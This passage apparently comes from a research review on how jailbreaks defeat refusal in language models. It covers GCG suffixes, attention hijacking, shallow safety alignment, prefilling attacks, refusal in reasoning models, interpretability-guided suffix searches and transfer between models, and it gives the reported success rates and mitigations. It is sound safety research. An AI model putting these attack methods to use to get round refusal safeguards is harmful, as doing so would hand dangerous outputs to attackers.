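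A defense based on the finding needs no retraining. It weakens the contributions that most dominate the final template tokens while the model processes a prompt. On a set of prompts with adversarial suffixes, this cut the attack success rate from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on three models. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by about two points or less.

The starting rate of 60% came from how the researchers mixed successful and unsuccessful attacks in the test set, so it isn't an estimate of how vulnerable these models are. The relative reductions of 60% to 85% are more meaningful and suggest that the mechanism matters for most of the successful attacks, though a sizeable minority still worked on one model.

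Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the mitigation only on existing suffixes, all found by searching against an undefended model, and they report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the mitigation could run a new search with it switched on, and the results don't show how well it would hold up. The stronger attack, by contrast, was compared directly with the ordinary attack on the same models.

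### Less of the request, or more of something else?

Hijacking could stop a refusal in two ways. The template tokens might simply receive too little from the harmful request, or the suffix might supply something that counteracts refusal. A simplified attention head shows the difference. Suppose that a head attends only to the request and the suffix, and that a share s of its attention goes to the suffix. Its output along the refusal direction is then

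(1 − s) × h + s × c

where h is what the request would contribute if it had all the attention, and c is the same for the suffix. Let h be 4. A neutral suffix (c = 0) that takes 20% of the attention leaves an output of 3.2. If it takes 70%, the output falls to 1.2 through dilution alone. A suffix that takes 70% and also points away from refusal, with c = −1, brings the output down to 0.5.

Hu and colleagues' attention rate tracks the share of attention that the request keeps. Ben-Tov and colleagues' dominance score reflects how much the suffix contributes overall, but not whether that contribution favors refusal. Neither measure shows how much of the suffix's effect comes from dilution.

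*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, gives evidence that the suffix does push against refusal. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify, such as the first token of a text or a punctuation mark. The study found that tokens in adversarial suffixes often become sinks. These tokens change the activations along the refusal direction, and these changes build up across layers until little of the refusal signal remains.

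The study also tested this causally: amplifying the influence of the suffix's sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These are the largest relative changes, so the typical effect was smaller. The results still show that the sinks matter in several models and for more than one method of making suffixes.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a compatible result when they studied individual attention heads. They started with roughly 10,000 prompts from several kinds of attack, including GCG, aimed at Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack, which left 176 for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in early layers, contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack.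 A similar number, mainly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack.

Yin and colleagues then divided each head's contribution between the request's words and the text the attacker had added. The request's words had similar effects on both groups of heads. The added text pushed the early group about 1.5 standard deviations below the level typical of harmless prompts, and the middle group about 1.5 above it. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the heads by how they changed under attack, but this analysis shows that the difference came from the added text. Text that merely diluted the request would have left the early heads near the harmless level, so the push below it suggests that the text also counteracts refusal.

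Yin and colleagues tested whether losing the early heads is enough to stop refusal. They used harmful requests with no jailbreak and pushed the outputs of eight of these heads away from refusal. Compliance rose from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Doing the same to about 20 randomly chosen heads produced only 4.0% and 10.2%. So changing a few heads is enough to stop most refusals in these two models. Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only this way, and their analysis leaves out the MLPs.

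They conclude that jailbreaks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them, but the signals do weaken. In the later layers they examined, the average strength of the heads' refusal-related activity under attack was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. This average ignores sign, so it counts activity against refusal the same as activity for it. The result shows that the model still treats an attack differently from a harmless prompt, but it is weaker evidence that half or more of the push towards refusal survives.

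### Why the opening of the reply is enough

Even a complete account of hijacking would explain only how a suffix changes the start of a reply. A model that began by agreeing could still stop a sentence later and refuse. Models often don't, because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product, which shows how this shortcut can arise:

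p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(the rest | request, first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If that token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest would follow with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe. But if someone gets the model past the first token, the rest is still 90% likely.

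The researchers found signs of this shortcut in two chat models from before 2025, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. On a set of 330 harmful requests, each model used one or two stock openings in about 96% of its replies. They also compared each chat model's token predictions on harmful answers with those of its pretrained version. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

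Starting a response with a stock refusal phrase produced much of the effect of safety training, even in a model without that training. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the model continue, the figure dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The pretrained model had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually go on declining.

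The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than this. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

The clearest support for the shallow training explanation comes from attacks that use no suffix. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, attacks on the Llama 2 7B chat model succeeded 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. Shallow training therefore accounts for a weakness that hijacking by a suffix can't explain.

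If GCG suffixes work because an agreeable opening is enough to make a model comply, a model that can recover from such an opening should resist them better. To test this, the researchers trained the Llama 2 7B chat model further on examples in which a harmful answer starts and then turns into a refusal, and repeated the attacks.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B (a 2023 model) | Success before the extra training | Success after |
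|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on requests from its original benchmark | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The prediction held only in part. The extra training stopped almost all attacks that supplied an opening, but GCG kept about 30% to 50% of its earlier success. A suffix must therefore do something that a supplied opening doesn't. Because the suffix stays in the prompt, it may keep influencing the model as it writes, which would help the attack overcome a later switch back to refusing. Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking experiment counts against this for Gemma2-2B, where the route from the suffix to the reply wasn't enough to sustain an attack. But Gemma2-2B hadn't been trained to switch back, so the suffix didn't have to overcome that behavior. Repeating the experiment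 on a model with the extra training would show whether the route becomes important.

Hijacking explains how the suffix gets the model to open with something other than a refusal, and shallow training explains why the model then tends to give the rest of the harmful answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results support both explanations, since the attack depended on activations that the model computes before it starts its response.

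The template tokens connect the two explanations. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted template tokens partway through a reply and found much stronger signs of harm at those tokens than at the tokens of the reply itself. Even a single token from the header that introduces the assistant's turn revealed these signs far better than a line break did. So a model that has started a harmful answer may still be able to detect the harm. But in an ordinary conversation, the header doesn't appear again until the next turn, after the answer is complete.

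## Do other kinds of jailbreak work in the same way?

Most of the evidence for hijacking comes from GCG suffixes, but many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. An attacker can set up a role-play, argue that the request is legitimate, reword it, or ask for the answer in an unusual format. An explanation that covers only suffixes would therefore be of limited use to attackers and defenders.

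### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak, including GCG, using 352 harmful requests and seven chat models from 2023 and 2024. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", which is the difference in mean activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it.

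The vectors for different types of jailbreak pointed in similar directions. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors' average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66. Translating requests into Italian, which failed as a jailbreak, produced a vector much less like the others, so the similarity isn't just a result of altering the prompt.

Ball and colleagues then ran the model on successful jailbreaks of every type while subtracting the vector for a single type. Whichever vector they used, average success fell from 100% to 18% or less, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced it only to between 57% and 85%. Even the vector from GCG's gibberish stopped attacks written in plain language.

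The researchers suspected that jailbreaks share an effect on harmfulness. In most models, successful attacks made activations at the end of the prompt less similar to a harmfulness direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors became much less effective in six of the seven models. In Vicuna 13B, subtracting the reduced vectors left 48% of attacks successful, compared with 2% for the full vectors. But the reduced vectors still worked better than random ones in every model, and in MPT 7B removing the direction made little difference. The effect on harmfulness therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of what jailbreaks share.

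The size of the drop in harmfulness also didn't predict how well an attack worked. One role-play attack caused a fairly small drop but succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B, while an attack that asked for poetry caused one of the largest drops and succeeded 30% of the time.

This direction may also measure something besides harmfulness. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, which a refusal direction would also do. When Ball and colleagues computed it from the whole prompt instead of the last token, most of the drops were smaller.

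### Does one type predict another?

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, a classifier trained to predict the success of some types should also predict the success of others. Kirch, Field and Casper tested this in 2024 in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) to predict whether Gemma 7B would comply, using its activations at the end of the prompt.

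A linear probe was right 93% of the time on attack types in the training data, and a nonlinear one 87%. On types left out of training, their average accuracy fell to 64% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a longer version of the paper, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found similar results in five models. Accuracy on types left out of training was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except in a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

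Both versions conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. But the probes may have learned only to recognize each attack method and how often it works, which wouldn't help with a new method. That could be enough to score well on Gemma 7B, where activations clustered by attack method and the best attack succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 4% for the median attack. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it first appears.

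Kirch and colleagues' results are compatible with Ball and colleagues' because the two groups made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed. Many types of jailbreak could lower the same signal, with other features determining whether that is enough to prevent a refusal. Different types could also work through different mechanisms that have the same final effect. Any attack that prevents a refusal has to weaken whatever produces it, and subtracting a jailbreak vector might reverse that weakening however the attack caused it.

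In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the routes themselves, using graphs that map which internal features influence which others on a particular prompt. They compared the graphs for 30 attacks on Llama 2 7B with those for harmless prompts, and measured how much the strongest paths changed. The amount of change correlated with the attacks' success (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The number of features that an attack suppressed had no clear relationship with its success.

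Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, and all four moved from a harmless topic to a related harmful one, so the correlation is weak evidence about other types. At least one "success" opened with words typical of a refusal, though the researchers report that longer versions went on to give technical content. When they tried the method on 500 more pairs of prompts with unrelated topics, the graphs shared no paths and the measure was zero every time. They also removed the three most prominent new features from each successful attack, and none of the four turned into a refusal. The study is too small to settle whether jailbreaks suppress safety features or bypass them. It also compared attacks with harmless prompts rather than with the unaltered harmful requests, so some of the rerouting may reflect the change of subject.

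### Two reasons a model might not refuse

A model might comply because it doesn't represent a request as harmful, or it might represent the harm and comply anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, so measuring both can help distinguish these failures.

Chua and colleagues did this for three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results on Qwen-2.5-7B.

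| Attack type | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | High | Low | Strong |
| Automated rewriting | Low | High | Strong |
| Request disguised as a coding task | Low | Low | Moderate |

Like a GCG suffix, the role-play attack suppresses refusal but not the harm signal. The coding disguise seems to prevent the model from detecting the harm at all when it processes the prompt.

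The result for role-play seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' finding that persona attacks lower harmfulness too. This could be because their harmfulness direction partly measures refusal, but the two groups also used different models and attacks.

Automated rewriting is puzzling for a different reason. The model complied even though the refusal signal was active, so an active signal isn't always enough to produce a refusal. The signals during the reply also call for some caution, because Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

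Refusal rates can't replace these internal measurements. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models harmful and harmless requests written in look-alike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. It would score very well on a benchmark with only harmful requests, even though its refusals no longer depended on harm. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the effect with probes but withdrew that analysis, so we don't know whether Llama's harm signal disappeared or just stopped affecting refusal.

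### Prefilled replies

Prefilling the reply is the clearest case of a model representing a request as harmful without refusing it. An attacker with some control over how the reply begins supplies its first few words. These words come after the prompt, so they don't change the prompt's activations.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) measured how strong the harm signal in the prompt was when this attack worked. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the supplied opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a linear probe for harm, the harmful requests that the model now answered scored an average of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.06 for harmless requests. Across four small models, the average for answered harmful requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Failure to detect the harm therefore doesn't explain why these models complied.

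The probe and the refusals might both have been responding to alarming words instead of harm. Kwon checked this with a pre-registered test, fixing the word list and labels before looking at the results. He sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words, with 120 in each group.

| Requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
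| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.04 |

Refusal depended mainly on whether a request was harmful, although alarming words seem to have caused many refusals of harmless requests. The two harmless groups came from different datasets, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap between them. A refusal rate of 100% could also hide a small effect of wording on harmful requests. SmolLM2, which refuses less often, refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. These results suggest that avoiding alarming words is not enough for a paraphrase to get past such models.

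To find out when the attack takes effect, Kwon added the harm direction back to the activations during the reply. Adding it over the first half restored refusal for 42% of requests, about as much as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first token alone restored only 9%.

Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens. In the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, the same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The result also held in a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model.

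A prefilled opening works largely because language models tend to continue what they have started, and much less because it disables a safety mechanism. This differs from the mechanism Ben-Tov and colleagues found for GCG suffixes, which may be why training Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings worked better against prefilling than against GCG.

### Refusal in reasoning models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to decide whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models of this kind. For each of 1,946 requests, the researchers generated five separate pieces of reasoning, and five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning agreed about whether to refuse much more than answers to the same request in general. So the models haven't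 always decided whether to refuse by the time they finish reading the prompt.

The researchers then looked at 32 requests per model for which the reasoning mattered most. In a DeepSeek model distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate its output), the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. Of two first sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. This looks like the shallow safety of ordinary chat models, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually.

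In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's written reasoning from the effect of its activations. They used 100 harmful requests that a distilled DeepSeek model refused, and pushed the model's activations away from refusal under different conditions.

| Activations | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | Original text kept | 39% |
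| Pushed away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written afresh during the push | 94% |
| Left alone | Text from the previous row | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model refuse even when its activations had shifted, and the altered reasoning made it comply about half the time without any push to its activations. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the reasoning and the activations. Yamaguchi and colleagues found similar evidence in their four models. Removing the refusal direction worked less reliably than it had in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

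But reasoning doesn't always protect a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the refusal signal through the reasoning of several models. In those that did poorly on safety tests, the signal stayed about as high as in safer models until the last few tokens before the answer, then dropped sharply. Those tokens belong to the template, so this may be another case where refusal depends on information in the template tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the refusal signal can also weaken as the reasoning gets longer.

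### Which repair fits which failure?

When a request activates a model's harm signal but the model still complies, the natural fix is to make that signal trigger a refusal. Chua and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to activate the harm and refusal signals together, both in the prompt and during the reply. The success rate fell from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasion attacks and from 47.0% to 6.0% for automated rewriting, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for requests disguised as coding tasks. This fits their explanation that the training can strengthen an existing harm signal but can't create one.

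Ordinary refusal training on the same data cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 3.7% and of rewriting attacks to 4.7%, so the large gains don't prove that linking the signals was necessary. But after ordinary training the model refused 24% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 3.5% after the linked training.

Kwon's experiments suggest that it also matters where the harm signal is strengthened. Adding the harm direction throughout the prompt and reply restored refusal for 58% of prefilled harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% of harmless ones. Adding it only during the reply restored refusal for 48% of the harmful requests, and the model refused 12% of the harmless ones. For reasoning models, a repair would also have to cover the written reasoning and the step from reasoning to answer.

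If the model misses the harm, it first has to learn to recognize it. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests among the examples that define the harm and refusal directions, but they haven't tested this. Another option is to check the reply, where the content may be plainer, although the harm signal there was only moderate for the coding disguise. Model size may also matter. The linked training cut that disguise's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 68.8% to 24.2%, a much larger drop than on the 8B model, possibly because the larger model understands more of the disguised request, which would give the training a stronger harm signal.

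## How much do these findings strengthen attacks on open models?

GCG searches for a suffix that produces an agreeable opening, without using information about how refusal works inside the model. The findings about harm and refusal signals suggest searching instead for a suffix that moves the model's activations out of the region associated with refusal, without specifying the wording of the response.

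Moving activations out of the refusal region can be easier than forcing a specific opening, because any activations outside the region count as success. GCG optimizes only for the opening the attacker specified, though a model could begin a harmful answer in many other ways. Checking a candidate suffix also takes less compute, because the relevant activations appear before the model writes a word and often well before its last layer.

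Neither target guarantees a harmful answer. A model can start by agreeing and then refuse, and a suffix can move the activations by changing the subject to something harmless.

### Probes, the refusal direction and attention heads

In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) tried three versions of the internal target on four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. All three used an adapted form of GCG's search, so the main change was the search objective.

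One version used linear probes trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and looked for suffixes that made the probes classify a harmful request as harmless. Another tried to reduce activity along the refusal direction, and the last tried to weaken the attention heads that seemed most important for refusal. To score the replies, the researchers filtered out stock refusals, had a language model judge the rest, and read the ambiguous cases themselves.

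| Model | Probes | Refusal direction | Attention heads | GCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% (unreliable) | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

The probe-guided attack beat GCG on every model, by 6 points on Qwen and by at least 80 on the two Llama models. On three of the four models, the probe-guided version did best, the version using the refusal direction came second, and the attention-guided version came last. On Gemma, the refusal direction did no better than GCG.

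The attention results are even weaker than they look. Winninger and colleagues counted success over several attempts, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. They also advise readers to disregard the 94% on Qwen, because targeting randomly picked heads worked about as well. That model was so easy to jailbreak that results on it are weak evidence of which knowledge helps.

The simplest finding, that harmful and harmless requests are linearly separable, was the most useful to the attack. The probes were over 95% accurate from an early stage of processing in Llama 3.2 1B. Training them took about 15 minutes on average and didn't require knowing which components produce a refusal. The attention version did require knowing this, which was difficult because three methods of finding the important heads gave different answers and the researchers had no good way to tell which was right.

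Knowledge of attention may still be useful to an attacker. Winninger and colleagues describe their own way of targeting components as naive, and Ben-Tov and colleagues made suffixes more universal by adding an attention target to GCG.

The gap between the probes and the refusal direction is odd, because the two should be nearly equivalent. A linear probe multiplies the activation x by a set of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and classifies the request by the sign of the result:

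w · x + b

Winninger and colleagues found that w pointed in almost the same direction as the refusal direction and that b was close to zero, so both versions pushed activations across roughly the same boundary. Yet one succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.2 1B and the other 53%. The researchers suspect that they formulated the refusal-direction target poorly. If so, much of the difference between the table's columns comes from engineering choices, and a better implementation could change the ranking of the three versions.

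### Was GCG a fair baseline?

The comparison with GCG may overstate the probes' advantage on Llama 3.2 3B and understate it on Gemma. GCG's zero on Llama 3.2 3B comes from only 24 attempts, and an attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail 24 times in a row about 8% of the time. On Gemma, the 53% is the share of requests that GCG broke within ten tries, while its success rate per attempt was 20%. The best-supported baseline on a resistant model is for Llama 3.2 1B, where GCG succeeded in 13 of 245 attempts, or about 5%, too far below 88% for bad luck to explain the gap.

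The probe-guided search was also much faster than GCG, taking between about 6 seconds and 4 minutes to produce a jailbreak, while GCG took between 35 and 117 minutes per attempt.

Winninger and colleagues compared their attack with a version of GCG that included several improvements on the original 2023 method, but it wasn't the strongest search available. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists a series of successors that search faster or more effectively. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Breadth Beats Depth* that several GCG-based attacks succeeded more often and ran faster after they broadened the search and focused it on the requests that were hardest to break. These improvements don't depend on knowing how a model represents refusal.

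Some baselines are weak because the researchers stopped the search early. In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) report that GCG succeeded only 5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and attribute this to modern safety training. But they ran it for 100 steps, while Winninger and colleagues ran it for at least 500, so the low score could mean either that the model is resistant or that the search was unfinished.

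Winninger and colleagues suggest that their gains were also large because developers hadn't yet trained models to resist attacks on internal representations. If so, the advantage could shrink once developers do.

### The same search with and without the refusal direction

A better test of how much interpretability contributes would keep the search the same and change only its target. Two 2026 studies did this with the refusal direction, and both found much smaller gains.

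*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) searched for a single suffix to use on many requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. It ran the search once with GCG's usual target and once with each of five targets based on the refusal direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, made a separate suffix for each of 22 harmful requests. Its method searches for a suffix that reproduces the activations caused by directly steering the model away from refusal.

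The two studies share two measures. One counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the other uses the HarmBench classifier to judge whether the reply was harmful.

| Study and model | Target | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakar and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Refusal direction | 91% | 1% |
| Cakar and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Agreeable opening (GCG) | 76% | 0% |
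| Akar, Gemma 2 2B | Refusal direction | 91% | 27% |
| Akar, Gemma 2 2B | Agreeable opening (GCG) | 36% | 14% |
| Akar, Qwen3 1.7B | Refusal direction | 91% | 41% |
| Akar, Qwen3 1.7B | Agreeable opening (GCG) | 100% | 50% |

The row for Cakar and colleagues shows the target that did best on refusal phrases. None of their five targets scored above 4% on the HarmBench classifier or above 9% on LlamaGuard, a second classifier. The model stopped using its usual refusals but hardly ever gave a harmful answer. Their GCG run scored zero, but GCG did far better on the same model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, so the zero probably reflects a short search and the requirement that one suffix work on every prompt.

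Akar's results are mixed. In a test of only 22 requests, using the refusal direction produced three more successes on Gemma and two fewer on Qwen3. The length of the search mattered at least as much. When Akar doubled the number of steps, success with the refusal direction on Qwen3 rose from 41% to 55%, above GCG's rate in the shorter search.

Akar also tried to check Winninger and colleagues' success rates by scoring their outputs with the HarmBench classifier. The rates were substantially lower than the published ones, which Akar attributes to the choice of judge. Akar reran their refusal-direction attack on Gemma, and none of the replies contained refusal phrases. But the classifier counted only 5% of the replies as harmful, or 23% with a change to where the attack read the activations, compared with the 54% Winninger and colleagues had reported for that model. Akar didn't rerun the probe-guided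 attack, so the strongest result in their paper still lacks an independent check.

A suffix can remove the refusal and still fail to produce a harmful answer. Akar's other experiment is evidence against one possible explanation, that the search can't get close enough to its target using real words. The same method, aimed at making a model answer English prompts in German, succeeded 87% of the time on Gemma and 97% on Qwen3, compared with 37% and 83% for GCG. Akar tried only one German opening for GCG, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, but it does show that a suffix can reproduce an internal change quite well.

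The weakness seems to come from the refusal target itself. When Akar pushed Gemma's activations away from refusal directly, with no suffix, only half the replies counted as harmful. A suffix that imitates this push is unlikely to do much better. However, the push affected only the template tokens, and a broader one might have worked more often.

Winninger and colleagues found that many of their failed attacks led the model to answer a different, harmless question, especially when the added text was long. Such a suffix meets the internal target because the model no longer represents the prompt as harmful. In one run on Llama 3.2 1B, 92 of 160 candidate suffixes succeeded, but the candidate closest to the target failed. Activations outside the refusal region are a useful sign that a jailbreak may work, but an attacker still has to check the replies.

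### Suppressing refusal without looking inside

An attack can also discourage refusal without using findings about activations. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue that GCG's usual target is a poor one and add a penalty for refusal wording in the model's output. Their attack still requires the weights, but not knowledge of where or how the model represents refusal.

Zhou and colleagues' attack is therefore a useful control. If GCG performs poorly mainly because it optimizes for an agreeable opening and does nothing else to prevent a refusal, a better output target should produce some of the gain that Winninger and colleagues attribute to interpretability. Zhou and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks and good results on new sets of requests. But they also changed the target in a second way, so the overall improvement doesn't measure the effect of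 the refusal penalty alone.

Winninger and colleagues compared their attacks only with GCG, not with a stronger attack that also ignores the model's internals. Interpretability therefore probably helps less than their results suggest, but it's hard to say how much less without a direct comparison on the same models and requests.

Attackers may also be able to save time without using findings about refusal. Cakar and colleagues replaced GCG's token-by-token search with a continuous one that kept the ordinary target of an agreeable opening. This cut the running time on Llama 2 7B from 81 minutes to about 2.5, and the suffixes produced responses without refusal phrases more often than GCG's did. However, they didn't use a harm classifier in that experiment, and in their other experiment the two measures gave very different results.

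### Small models and familiar requests

Winninger and colleagues built their probes from 60 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite. They took both these and their test requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, so the two sets appear to overlap. AdvBench is repetitive, and 46% of it concerns cybersecurity. The researchers found that their probes had picked up this bias towards cybersecurity, and that attacks on other subjects often drifted towards programming. Success on requests that resemble the training data is weaker evidence that the attack would work on unfamiliar requests.

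It's also unclear how well the results carry over to larger models. Ratnakar and Vats found the separation that the probes exploit in Llama-3.1-8B and report the same pattern in the Qwen and Gemma families, so it isn't limited to small models. But a clear boundary inside a model doesn't mean that a few added words can push a request across it. When Cakar and colleagues ran their continuous search on Gemma 3 models, the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. That search didn't use the refusal direction, and a longer one might have done better on the largest model.

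An attacker who has a model's weights has less need for a suffix. On Llama 2 7B, Cakar and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the activations while the model ran, and the HarmBench classifier judged 62% of the replies harmful, compared with at most 4% for any of their suffixes. Arditi and colleagues, who introduced a permanent version of this removal, thought that even their method only "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open models. The advantage of a suffix is that it is ordinary text, so an attacker can send it to a model whose weights they don't have.

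## Do attacks built on one model's internals work on other models?

Knowledge of an open model's internals helps an attacker against a closed model only if the resulting suffixes transfer, meaning they also work on the closed model. Suffixes can also transfer between requests on the same model. An attacker with few attempts gains most from a suffix that works on many requests.

### What predicts transfer

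Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models from 2023 and 2024. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

They asked whether three quantities could predict which combinations would succeed. Let a be the activation for a request alone, a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, and r̂ the refusal direction, scaled here to length 1.

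alignment with refusal = a · r̂

push away from refusal = a · r̂ − a′ · r̂

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) that is perpendicular to r̂

In the two-number space used earlier, r̂ was (0.8, 0.6). A request with activation (5, 3) has an alignment of 5.8. Suppose a suffix moves the activation to (2, 2), which has an alignment of 2.8. The push is 5.8 − 2.8 = 3. The whole change is (−3, −1), and subtracting the part along r̂ leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the orthogonal shift is 1. This suffix mostly moves the activation away from refusal.

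Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each quantity relates to success when the others stay the same. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. A coefficient of 1.06, for example, multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
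| Alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A larger push away from refusal predicted success in all four models. This push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own alignment with refusal mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and its sign differed between models. When considered alone, a larger orthogonal shift predicted success in all four, probably because suffixes that push hard away from refusal also tend to shift activations in other directions.

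Part of this result nearly restates how refusal works. Subtracting the push from a request's alignment gives the refusal score that remains with the suffix in place (2.8 in the example), and models would be expected to comply more often when that score is low. The push depends on both the suffix and the request, so measuring it requires running the two together through the model, and an attacker can't make that measurement on a closed model. The three quantities and their interactions explained only 19% of the variation in success on Llama 3.2, compared with 50% to 69% on the other models.

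Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one request would work on another. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a compatible result for Mistral 7B. Suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of cybercrime requests, but on 79% of requests in an "illegal" category and 100% of misinformation requests.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a larger push and a lower alignment with refusal again predicted success. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that no effects in the regression were significant.

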